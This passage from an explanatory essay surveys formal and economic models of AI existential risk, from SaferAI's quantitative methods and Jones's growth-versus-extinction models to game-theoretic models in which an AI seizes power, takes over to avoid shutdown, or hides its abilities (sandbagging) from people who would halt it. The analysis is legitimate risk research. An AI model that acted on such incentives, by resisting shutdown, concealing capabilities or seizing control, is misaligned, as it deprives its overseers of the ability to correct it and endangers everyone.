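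A third commenter expected Cowen to say he wanted a model of the claim that "misaligned AI can cause catastrophes". An economist would include the AI laboratories, the AIs, and perhaps regulators and thieves, state what each wants, and see what happens when they respond to one another. The second commenter replied that this would be the wrong tool for some questions, such as how governments might respond to waves of climate refugees. The third answered that economists distinguish models from survey results, and that Cowen was not asking for survey results.

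The third commenter read Cowen correctly. Cowen had asked Hendrycks for a model of people's choices, and the Analytica network doesn't represent anyone making choices. Like Carlsmith's list of premises, the network can't show how a new law would change the probabilities. The second commenter still has a point about standards, since somebody would also have to judge how strong each incentive is in a model of incentives.

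### Methods from nuclear safety, insurance and cybersecurity

By 2025, researchers were adapting methods that other industries use for rare accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks experts for estimates where records are too scarce, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites this practice as a precedent for AI. US aviation regulators set a numerical target, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

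Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI set out the most detailed version in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They estimate each factor first without AI and then with it. The numbers below are invented.

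| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group in a year | 50 | 80 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage from each success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage in a year | $20 million | $86.4 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage more than quadruples. A defence that halved the success rate in the table's second column would save $43.2 million a year.

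To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues use *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. They ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest an AI can do, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with that AI would be to succeed at a given step. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that anyone can use to look up a new AI's estimated risk by its score. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers, and revise them. A network then combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

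In each run, the computer takes all its values from a single expert. This keeps a consistently pessimistic expert's values together, avoiding the mixing that weakened Bates's result.

As a check, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert a list of twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and a subject with many past cases. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to attack scenarios and calculates how much each factor contributes to the increase in harm.

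Under a US terrorism insurance programme, the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an event that has never happened, a bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating losses from AI disasters in a similar way. One team would write detailed disaster scenarios, and separate underwriters would estimate their probabilities and costs. The paper's simplest model is a standard insurance model in which disasters occur at random and each causes a random loss. If a disaster occurs every 50 years on average and costs $100 billion on average, the expected loss is $2 billion a year.

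Carpenter and colleagues argue that the hardest part is knowing which events to include. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Writing scenarios moves some events from the third group to the second. An analyst who uses only past losses would give every unprecedented disaster a probability of zero. However, a frightening scenario may prove very unlikely once an underwriter works through its details.

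### What these methods can say about loss of control

Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it also suits biological and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI, because each involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They make no such claim for bias or labour market disruption, and they don't add up the risks from their scenarios to estimate the total risk from AI.

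Loss of control has no historical baseline from before advanced AI, so the whole estimate has to come from judgement about the new systems. For cyberattacks, an expert can start with those recorded before criminals had AI and estimate the change. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts can overestimate a theoretical risk simply because people discuss it a lot. Smaller incidents, such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, now provide some data on how often AI agents exceed their instructions, but a count of such incidents is little help in estimating how often one would become a catastrophe.

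The method also handles extreme outcomes poorly. The experts' ranges express uncertainty about the average result, and Murray and colleagues say this probably understates the total risk when a few enormous losses account for most of the harm. They recommend modelling such cases separately. Extinction is the most extreme case, and an insurer's dollar figure is a poor measure of it.

If an AI deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*, every estimate that relies on its scores would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that in a fuller network, the probability of underestimating an AI's abilities would matter more than any other input. An expert can estimate that probability too, but whether an AI would hide its abilities depends on what it wants and what it expects to gain, and the network represents neither.

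## Economic models in which an AI chooses to take over

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* includes an AI's goals and what it would gain by seizing power, both of which the probability networks leave out. A blogger posted it in 2024 on a new blog, Crossing the Rubicon, as a direct answer to Cowen. At first the blogger thought a model would be a waste of time, because a modeller has enough freedom to get almost any result and Cowen did not seem open to persuasion.

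### An economy with an option to kill everyone

The model starts from a *Walrasian* exchange economy, a textbook set-up named after the economist Léon Walras, in which nobody produces anything. Each consumer starts with some of every good, always wants more of every good, and trades at market prices. In equilibrium, all consumers have the best bundle they can afford, and the total demand for each good equals the amount that exists.

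One of the consumers is a superintelligent AI. Before trading starts, it can kill all the others and take their goods. The blogger writes k = 1 if it does and k = 0 if it doesn't, which gives the AI this budget:

value of what the AI consumes = (1 − k) × value of its own goods + k × value of everyone's goods

According to the theorem, there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and no other equilibrium gives the AI higher utility.

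Suppose the only goods are energy and machine parts. The AI starts with 9 units of energy and 1 of parts. People, treated as one consumer, start with 1 unit of energy and 9 of parts. Each side's utility is √(energy × parts), so both want a balanced mix. Without trade, the AI's utility is √(9 × 1) = 3. In the trading equilibrium, one unit of energy buys one unit of parts. The AI sells 4 units of energy, and both sides end up with 5 units of each good and a utility of 5. If the AI instead kills everyone and takes their goods, it has 10 units of each and a utility of 10.

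To prove the theorem, the blogger sets k = 1 and chooses prices at which the AI wants to buy exactly the goods that exist. In the example, equal prices work, because an AI that can afford 20 units will choose 10 of each good. No other equilibrium can be better for the AI, because in this one it already consumes everything.

The assumptions rule out a peaceful equilibrium. Killing everyone raises the AI's budget at any prices, and an AI that always wants more of every good can use the larger budget. The post allows for a tie if the AI already gets everything it wants, but this contradicts the assumption that it always wants more.

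The blogger admitted that adding the option to seize control felt "almost like cheating". The post addressed people who deny that killing everyone and taking their goods would be optimal for most utility functions. The blogger suspected that these people really disagreed about something else, and wanted them to say what it was.

### When trade beats attack

In the blogger's model, an attack uses no resources, destroys nothing and never fails. The goods exist whether or not anyone is alive to make them. The extensions below, which are not in the post, change these assumptions one at a time.

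Suppose an attack succeeds with probability q, and a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing. Attacking is worth 10q on average and trading is worth 5, so the AI should attack only if q is above 50%. If the fighting destroys a fifth of all goods, success is worth 8 and q must be above 62.5%.

A richer AI has less to gain from an attack. One that owned 90% of the economy by value would get a utility of 9 from trade, so it would expect to gain from attacking only if its chance of winning were above 90%. But it might also be much more likely to win, so its wealth alone would not make people safe.

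When an attack can fail, the result also depends on how quickly additional goods become less valuable to the AI. If we take the square root of every utility, trade is worth 2.24 and a successful attack 3.16. The AI still prefers more to less, but it now needs a 71% chance of success before it will attack.

A commenter on the post wanted the model to include what other agents can produce. The AI might be better off letting people live, or even helping them produce more, if they had a *comparative advantage* in some goods. They would have this advantage if they gave up less of other things to make those goods than the AI would, even if the AI were better at making everything.

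Suppose people's 9 units of parts exist only if people are alive to make them. An AI that kills everyone then has 10 units of energy, its own unit of parts, and whatever parts it can make without people.

| Share of people's parts the AI can replace | Utility after killing everyone | Chance of success needed to beat trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | Trade is always better |
| One sixth | 5.0 | Trade is never worse |
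| One third | 6.3 | 79% |
| Two thirds | 8.4 | 60% |
| All | 10.0 | 50% |

If the AI can't replace any of the parts, it will trade even if an attack is certain to succeed. But if it can replace a little more than a sixth of them, such an attack becomes worthwhile, because the AI would no longer have to give up energy to get parts.

The AI may also do better by keeping people alive and taking most of the goods than by trading with people or killing them. Suppose people can survive and keep working with 1 unit of each good. An AI strong enough to take the rest would have 9 units of each and a utility of 9, which is much better for it than trade. Until it can replace about 79% of people's parts, this is also better for it than killing everyone. Comparative advantage can therefore give an AI a reason to keep people alive without giving it a reason to pay them well.

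### The blogger's replies to objections

The blogger expected some readers to object that an AI won't be able to kill everyone, but the model doesn't address this objection. The blogger worried that an AI running many copies of itself could gain a huge technological lead, and cited Ely and Szentes for a formal account of how self-copying AIs gain power. That paper offers limited support, because its machines crowd people out of the economy without planning or fighting.

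Like Bensinger, the blogger did not expect rival AIs to protect people, and thought they would probably divide what they took among themselves, especially if there were only a few leading models. Anyone relying on AIs being too weak to take over should also support safeguards that keep them that way.

Another objection is that developers will choose a safe utility function rather than pick one at random. The blogger answered that nobody has yet specified a function that is both safe and useful, and nobody knows how to give one to an AI. The blogger was quite optimistic about AIs with easily satisfied wants, which might have no reason for violence, but expected competitors without such limits to do better. As a compromise, governments could require AI laboratories to show that the goals they give to agents are safe. If safe goals are easy to find, the laboratories will find this rule easy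 to meet.

The blogger partly agreed with the third objection, that a utility function does not describe current language models well. But the blogger expected laboratories to build agents that search through many possible actions and compare the results with a goal, because such agents have a large performance advantage. Laboratories now sell agents that work for long periods on their own, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, though this doesn't show that these agents maximize any fixed utility function.

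### Two models without a decision

In 2023 another writer, who had found Cowen's challenge through the Manifold question, proposed a model called TrojanGDP. The writer thought Cowen had put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since drug companies have to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, but also wanted a model and had not found one.

TrojanGDP multiplies the chance of losing control of AI by the chance that losing control would be catastrophic. It has two inputs. The first, r, comes from a competition in which organizers hide "Trojans" in a language model. These are phrases that trigger a particular bad output, and r is the share of them that testers find. The second, g, is the share of economic output (GDP) that AI produces. The model can be written as

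minimum risk = (1 − r) × 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6g))

If testers find 80% of the triggers, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% when AI produces half of GDP and about 18% when it produces 90%.

The 3 and the 6 come from a small data set of slave revolts. The writer thought revolts began to succeed only where enslaved people made up 25 to 30% of the population, and that most still failed. In Haiti, where a revolt succeeded, the figure was about 90%. The writer had low confidence in the two numbers and acknowledged the comparison might wrongly project human desires for freedom onto machines.

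The model uses data, as Cowen had asked, but the data are about other things. Finding planted phrases is not the same as controlling an AI that makes plans, and there is no evidence that AI's share of GDP affects the risk of revolt the way the enslaved share of a population does. The formula also gives a risk of about 1% when AI produces nothing, if r is 80%. The writer called the result a lower bound because a company might test its AI less thoroughly than the competitors do. In that case r would overstate people's control, but the revolt curve could still overstate the risk.

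The deception simulation posted under the LessWrong version of Cowen's challenge shows alignment rising and then collapsing. It doesn't model a decision either, because its AI never weighs deception against honesty. Its author called it preliminary, shared the code, and asked for help improving it. Cowen seems right that it was not evidence, since its inputs were not measurements.

### An AI that people might shut down

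Newer models do include the decision, and they differ over why an AI would attack. In Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, the AI earns one unit of reward per time step until people shut it down. It can instead take over, paying a one-time cost and ending the risk of shutdown forever. The AI values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of its value now. If p is the chance of shutdown in each step, it takes over when the cost is less than

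γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, taking over is worth 99 units before subtracting its cost and cooperating is worth about 50, so the AI takes over if the cost is below about 49. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, takes over only if the cost is below about 3.7.

In Saklakov's model, people can also respond to the AI. If the AI would gain from taking over, people who know this will try to shut it down first, so there is no stable peace. If taking over would leave the AI worse off, peace is possible but not guaranteed, since each side may still attack out of fear of the other.

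In this model, as in the blogger's, a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, the more patient AI would attempt a takeover only with at least about a 51% chance of success, even if taking over cost nothing. Cutting the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step would raise that threshold to about 92%, because cooperating would be less risky for the AI. If cooperating carried no risk of shutdown, the AI would not attempt a takeover at all.

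The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar point without mathematics in *i think we will be ok*. He argues that a superintelligence would kill people only if it felt threatened, and that people won't threaten something so valuable to them. His argument counters the motive in Saklakov's model but not the one in the blogger's model, where the AI faces no threat and attacks to get people's goods.

### Why a bargain might fail

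In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI & Society*, 2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks why an AI and humanity would fight when they could divide the goods peacefully. He uses a standard model of war. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the goods, each can expect 40% of the total from fighting (0.5 × 0.8). Both do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

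Disagreement about who would win can eliminate these bargains. If the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 64% of what is at stake. If people think they have a 50% chance, they will insist on at least 40%, and the two demands total at least 104%. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war like this.

Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, an AI that is gaining power may be unable to make a credible promise. Suppose there are 100 units of goods to divide this year and 100 next year. A war now would destroy 20% of the goods in both years, and the winner would keep the rest. People have a 70% chance of winning now but only 10% next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 160 = 112 units to them. If they wait, the AI will have to leave them only 0.1 × 80 = 8 units next year. Even if it gave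 them all 100 units this year, they would get only 108, so they attack. A binding promise of 60 units a year would be better for both sides.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal way to make such promises. In their basic game, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts would allow repeated trade, which would make peace worth more.

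How much peace must be worth for the AI to keep it depends on what the AI could get by attacking. If the AI relied on people so much that peace was worth 4,000 to it and a surprise attack only 3,000, it would keep the peace as long as it expected people to do the same. If it relied on them less, so that peace was worth 3,500 and a surprise attack 4,000, it would still attack.

Goldstein compares AIs far stronger than humanity to people stepping on anthills, and excludes them because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict. Salib and Goldstein also set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, which is the kind of AI the blogger's model is about.

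### Trading with an AI that could take everything

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, accepts that a superintelligence may be misaligned, acquisitive and far stronger than people, but argues that it may still limit what it takes. Suppose it could either steal 100 units now and only 10 a year afterwards, because discouraged people would produce less, or tax people 40 units a year and leave them a reason to keep working. It will choose the tax if its yearly discount factor is at least (100 − 40) / (100 − 10), or about 0.67.

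Patience therefore makes Thompson's AI safer, because that AI is already secure and a longer view gives it more future taxes to lose. Saklakov's AI can still be shut down, so it has more to protect if it is patient, which makes it more dangerous. Developers would need to know which situation an AI would be in before training it to care only about the near future.

Thompson also considers people moving to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. If the AIs don't collude, this limits theft just as losing customers limits a shop's prices. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay in advance if people refused to produce more than they needed to survive, since it can't steal what they haven't made. The argument is good for labour but weaker for zinc, Thompson's own example, because the ore is already in the ground and an AI with its own machines could mine it.

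The AI's restraint depends on people being more useful to it than whatever would replace them. If it could kill everyone and have machines produce 40 units a year for it indefinitely, it would never choose the tax, however patient it was. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI would do better to spend its computing power on harder problems and leave zinc to people. But *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) finds that in any equilibrium of its model, people gain no economic benefit from trade with AIs much more powerful than they are.

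### When the AI no longer needs people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when peaceful trade leaves people at least as well off as before AI. Suppose they need 20% of all resources for this. An AI that doesn't care about them will agree to leave them more than that only if the fraction of its output that it would lose without their help, plus the fraction they could destroy in a conflict, exceeds 20%. Such an agreement is possible if these fractions are 15% and 10%, but not if the AI learns to do more for itself and the first falls to 5%.

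If the AI becomes ten times more productive but still relies on people for the same share of its output, the first fraction doesn't change. The second fraction falls unless people can also do ten times as much damage. Even when a good agreement is possible, an AI with enough bargaining power can offer people just enough to keep them working. They may accept a deal that leaves them worse off than before AI, because refusing would be even worse.

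Comparative advantage guarantees that people's work adds something, but their work needs to add more than a decent life costs. Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Competition between AIs for human workers can raise people's share, but not above what their work adds. Competition between people lowers their share, because an AI that can buy the same work from several groups need not pay any of them well.

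Growth might mean that supporting people takes only a tiny share of all resources, but an AI that didn't care about them would still lose something on every unit of resources it left them. To leave them any, it would have to care about them at least a little, and if its goals were insatiable, it would have to care more and more as it became more capable.

Mohseni also models the AI's decision whether to hide its ability, which the deception simulation left out. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by hiding its ability, unless it loses too much by hiding it or the hiding is too easy to detect. An aligned AI that values continuing to run has the same incentive, so people who caught an AI doing badly on purpose would not know whether it was misaligned.

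| Model | What the AI gains by attacking | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* | Everyone's goods | Nothing |
| Saklakov | Safety from shutdown | The cost of taking over |
| Goldstein | A chance at all the disputed goods | The risk of losing and the destruction caused by war |
| Thompson | What people own now | Sanctions, rival AIs, or the loss of what people would make later |
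| Mohseni | The resources people use | Needing people, fearing them or caring about them |

Cowen could inspect the assumptions in every one of these models, and unlike Carlsmith's list of premises, the models give results that change with policy. But none of the authors estimated the inputs from data. Mohseni assumes that AI will come to need people less, and recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires human work. AI's dependence on people may continue if new tasks that only people can do keep appearing.

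## Economic models that take the chance of extinction as given

The models of an AI's choice to attack include its motives, but their inputs are mostly guesses. Other economists assumed a probability of extinction and worked out how people should respond to it. Similarly, a homeowner who knows the chance of a fire and the value of the house can decide how much to spend on sprinklers without knowing how fires start.

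Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist, lectured on such a model at Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, on 26 May, eleven days after EconTalk released its interview with Cowen. The peer-reviewed journal *American Economic Review: Insights* later published his paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

### Trading survival for growth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, working-paper version) begins with a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If people are still alive when the society stops using the AI, they keep the level of consumption they have reached.

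The best time to stop using AI depends on how much consumption people would give up for a year of life. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. The expected loss of life from another year of AI use is therefore worth 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should continue. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss is also 10%, and society should stop.

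How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ, that measures how sharply the utility function curves. With γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility can never pass a ceiling. If today's consumption is 1, Jones's numbers give these utilities:

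| Consumption | γ = 1: 6 + ln(c) | γ = 2: 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 | 10 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 |

With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c) years of consumption. That value reaches 10 when ln(c) = 4, so c = e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth, that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%. So society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich.

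With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have faced a 4% risk of extinction.

If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss from the first year of use is 2% × 6 = 12%, which exceeds the 10% gain, so society should never turn the AI on, whichever utility function it has. With logarithmic utility, raising the risk from 1% to 2% therefore cuts the optimal period of use from 40 years to zero. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up". He also points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because they have more to gain from extra consumption.

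### Longer lives

Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people first use the AI, and compares the result with ordinary growth of 2% a year. It also allows for medical progress. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
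| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones discounts the future at 2% a year, half for impatience and half for the chance that a person dies. Unlimited consumption gives a utility of 7 a year, worth 7 / 0.02 = 350 in total. Ordinary growth is worth 325, because utility rises slowly toward the same ceiling. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival is above 325/350, or 92.9%, which means a chance of extinction below 7.1%.

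Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, makes far more difference than unlimited wealth. The utility from extra consumption soon approaches its ceiling, while each extra year of life adds a full year's utility. The effect is even stronger for people who care more about the distant future. When Jones lowers the discount rate almost to zero, the acceptable risk in the unlimited-consumption case with γ = 2 falls to 3.1% without medical progress but rises to 91% with it.

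That last result would surprise many people who worry about extinction because of the future generations it would prevent. It relies on a utilitarian sum in which longer lives mean more people alive at any time, so doubling lifespans can make up for a large chance of extinction. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse could lead to more caution.

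### Waiting to learn more

Jones leaves out the option of delaying until the risk is lower. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that can learn about a technology's dangers over time. It considers damage from misuse in many sectors of the economy, some of which can be hard to reverse but need not include extinction.

An example with invented numbers shows why waiting can be better than adopting a technology immediately. Suppose a technology would bring $10 million a year for 20 years if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case using it does $300 million of permanent damage and brings no benefit. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 300 = $150 million. If a year of harmless tests would reveal whether it is dangerous, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 190 = $171 million, since only one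 year of benefits is lost. Waiting is therefore worth $21 million more, even though adopting the technology now also has a positive expected value.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt such a technology gradually at first, then faster. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. They also find that firms that don't pay for all the damage they cause adopt it inefficiently. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarizes their tentative advice as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

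This approach works best when early mistakes are small enough to learn from. Evidence about extinction risk would have to come from tests and smaller accidents. If an AI behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, people would learn less by waiting than the model assumes.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build the AI despite the risk and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value an American's life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

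In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction ten years from now, and spending on safety can remove at most half of that risk. Each full year's GDP spent would halve whatever removable risk was left. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, so 0.5^1.58, or about a third, of the removable risk remains, and the total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%.

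Jones then drew the inputs at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These figures exclude future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the main result from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

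However, the March 2025 draft appears to undercount the cost of reducing the risk. Jones's formula compares the benefit of ten years of spending with only one year of lost consumption. He values a life at 180 years of consumption, so lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth at most 0.6 years of consumption to each person. Achieving that reduction takes 15.8% of GDP for ten years, which costs each person 1.58 years of consumption. If the formula counted all ten years of cost, people should spend nothing in the main case. Spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and spending 15.8% of GDP would be justified only at a risk of 10%, rather than 1%.

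Many people in the debate give probabilities above 2.4%, so they could still support heavy spending. A reader who accepts Jones's 1% could support it only by counting future generations or assuming that spending reduces the risk more effectively. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

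### The economics of p(doom)

Jones assumes a single number for the risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first divide it into steps, in a paper that they had released as a draft in 2025. They consider "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people. It arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions in society with probability p₂. It is then misaligned with probability p₃. If it is aligned at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it isn't *corrigible*, meaning that it will not correct its goals when they turn out to be harmful. The formula is

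p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If arrival and takeover are certain and the other two probabilities are 10%, p(doom) is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. The calculation resembles Carlsmith's list of premises but adds a second route to catastrophe.

Growiec and Prettner also describe five ways in which an AI in charge of the economy could kill everyone. In the first, its goal covers only part of what people need. For example, if people need both food and fresh water but the AI's utility function counts only food, the AI supplies no water, because doing so would use resources that could produce food. In the second, it doesn't care about people at all, and in the third, its goal includes something lethal, such as a highly addictive drug. Side effects of rapid growth may also build up while the AI refuses to change course. Finally, the AI may stop working after people have forgotten how to live without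 it.

These cases come closer to Cowen's request than Jones's papers do, because the deaths follow from the AI's goals and resources. But each case begins after the AI has taken over. Growiec and Prettner argue in words that competition will push people to hand over control, since slow human decisions would hold back growth, and that the AI will not give control back. Their equations do not model those choices.

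The welfare calculation uses only the probability and date of extinction, not how people die. In the main case, a successful takeover raises growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and the curvature of utility is 1.5. A planner acting for everyone would then accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain to come later, the planner would go ahead only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

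| Curvature of utility | Highest acceptable risk | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 |

The last column, which follows from Growiec and Prettner's utility function and results, explains much of the difference from Jones. They assign zero utility to death and to consuming about one 47,000th of what people consume today. On that scale, people today are so close to maximum utility that even enormous wealth adds almost nothing, while losing a year of life takes away a great deal. Jones chose his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with the values US agencies use. Using Jones's value of life in Growiec and Prettner's main case, with nothing else changed, would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

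James Pethokoukis, a writer who favours faster technological progress, complained about this kind of sensitivity in *The economics of AI apocalypse* (2025). He wrote that the conclusions depend on assumptions about risk and future value that nobody can prove, and that slightly different assumptions lead to different advice. He reported an acceptable risk of less than one in 100,000 from the 2025 draft. The 2026 version's main case uses a curvature of 1.5, and its acceptable risk is about 240 times as high as with a curvature of 2.

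Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would pay to remove the risk altogether. With logarithmic utility, they would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If p₃ and p₄ were both 1%, with the delayed extinction coming after 50 years, they would still give up about 25%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

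However, willingness to pay doesn't show how much to spend. A patient might give up a whole fortune for a cure, but has no reason to spend it on a treatment that doesn't work. Growiec and Prettner, unlike Jones, do not estimate how much safety an extra dollar buys. Still, the world was spending so little in 2020 that there is probably something useful left to fund.

### Whether these models answer Cowen

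These papers meet several of Cowen's requirements. They state their assumptions in equations, and the two on AI adoption, one by Jones and one by Acemoglu and Lensman, appeared in the same well-known journal. Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, in July 2023.

Growiec and Prettner had more trouble publishing their paper. Growiec wrote on LessWrong that journals had rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. When a journal did send it out, one referee objected that its probabilities were subjective and had no empirical support. Growiec replied that their main conclusion did not depend on any particular probability. *Economic Modelling* published the paper in 2026, and the authors posted the files needed to reproduce its results.

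A small literature has also formed. Gans (2024) builds on both Jones and Acemoglu and Lensman, and Judith Chevalier's comment on Jones's paper on spending appears in the same volume as that paper. A forum post, "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk", extends Jones's first paper to the question of how long society should pause. Its author added a correction in August 2025 because the code had sometimes failed to find the best length of pause. Cowen wanted a literature partly so that people would find and fix mistakes like this.

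But Cowen had asked for a model of how the world would end. Jones's equations would be the same if the 1% were the chance of an asteroid strike, and he says they could apply to one. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million would find no reason in the equations to change that estimate. The referee who called the probabilities unsupported made a point similar to Cowen's, and Growiec's reply works only for readers who already accept that the risk isn't negligible.

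For those readers, the models can still change the argument about policy. Carlsmith's original numbers imply a risk of about 8% once people can build the systems he describes. In Jones's second model with γ = 2, that risk is too high to accept for 10% growth alone but well worth accepting if AI also halves the death rate. Two people could therefore agree on p(doom) and still disagree about a pause because one of them expects AI to cure cancer. They would do better to argue about medicine than about power-seeking.

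All of the models measure costs and benefits to society as a whole, but a company deciding whether to build a dangerous AI would take most of the profit and bear only a small part of the risk. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an *externality*. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, calls extinction "the last externality". Such a cost gives governments a reason to intervene even if they don't know exactly how a catastrophe would happen.

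Choosing what to pay for requires knowing more about how AI could cause extinction. If the main danger is an AI that hides its goals, the money should go to research on detecting deception. If the main danger is companies racing to hand over control to AI, better detection may do little without rules that slow them all down. In Jones's model, how much to spend depends on what share of the risk spending can remove and how quickly. His main case assumes it can remove half, and a better estimate would require the explanation of the danger that Cowen was asking for.

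## Theorems offered as partial models

When Cowen told Roberts that nobody had produced a single model, researchers had already proved theorems about separate steps of the argument for catastrophe. Some concern why an AI might have reason to stay switched on and keep its options open. Another shows how an AI that pursues only part of what people want can leave them worse off than before. None of the theorems shows that AI would end the world, but anyone can inspect their assumptions, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had published them.

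Theorems played little part in the replies to Cowen. Commenters on the effective altruism forum's copy of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* pointed to Carlsmith's report and to a home-made simulation. On the LessWrong copy, one commenter thought instrumental convergence mattered mostly where a single agent could become more powerful than everyone else combined, but did not mention a theorem about it. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* said that killing everyone is optimal for "most utility functions" but did not cite the researchers who had tried to prove something similar. Two researchers at DeepMind cited these theorems in the spring of 2023, but to extend them rather than to answer Cowen.

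### Most goals favour keeping options open

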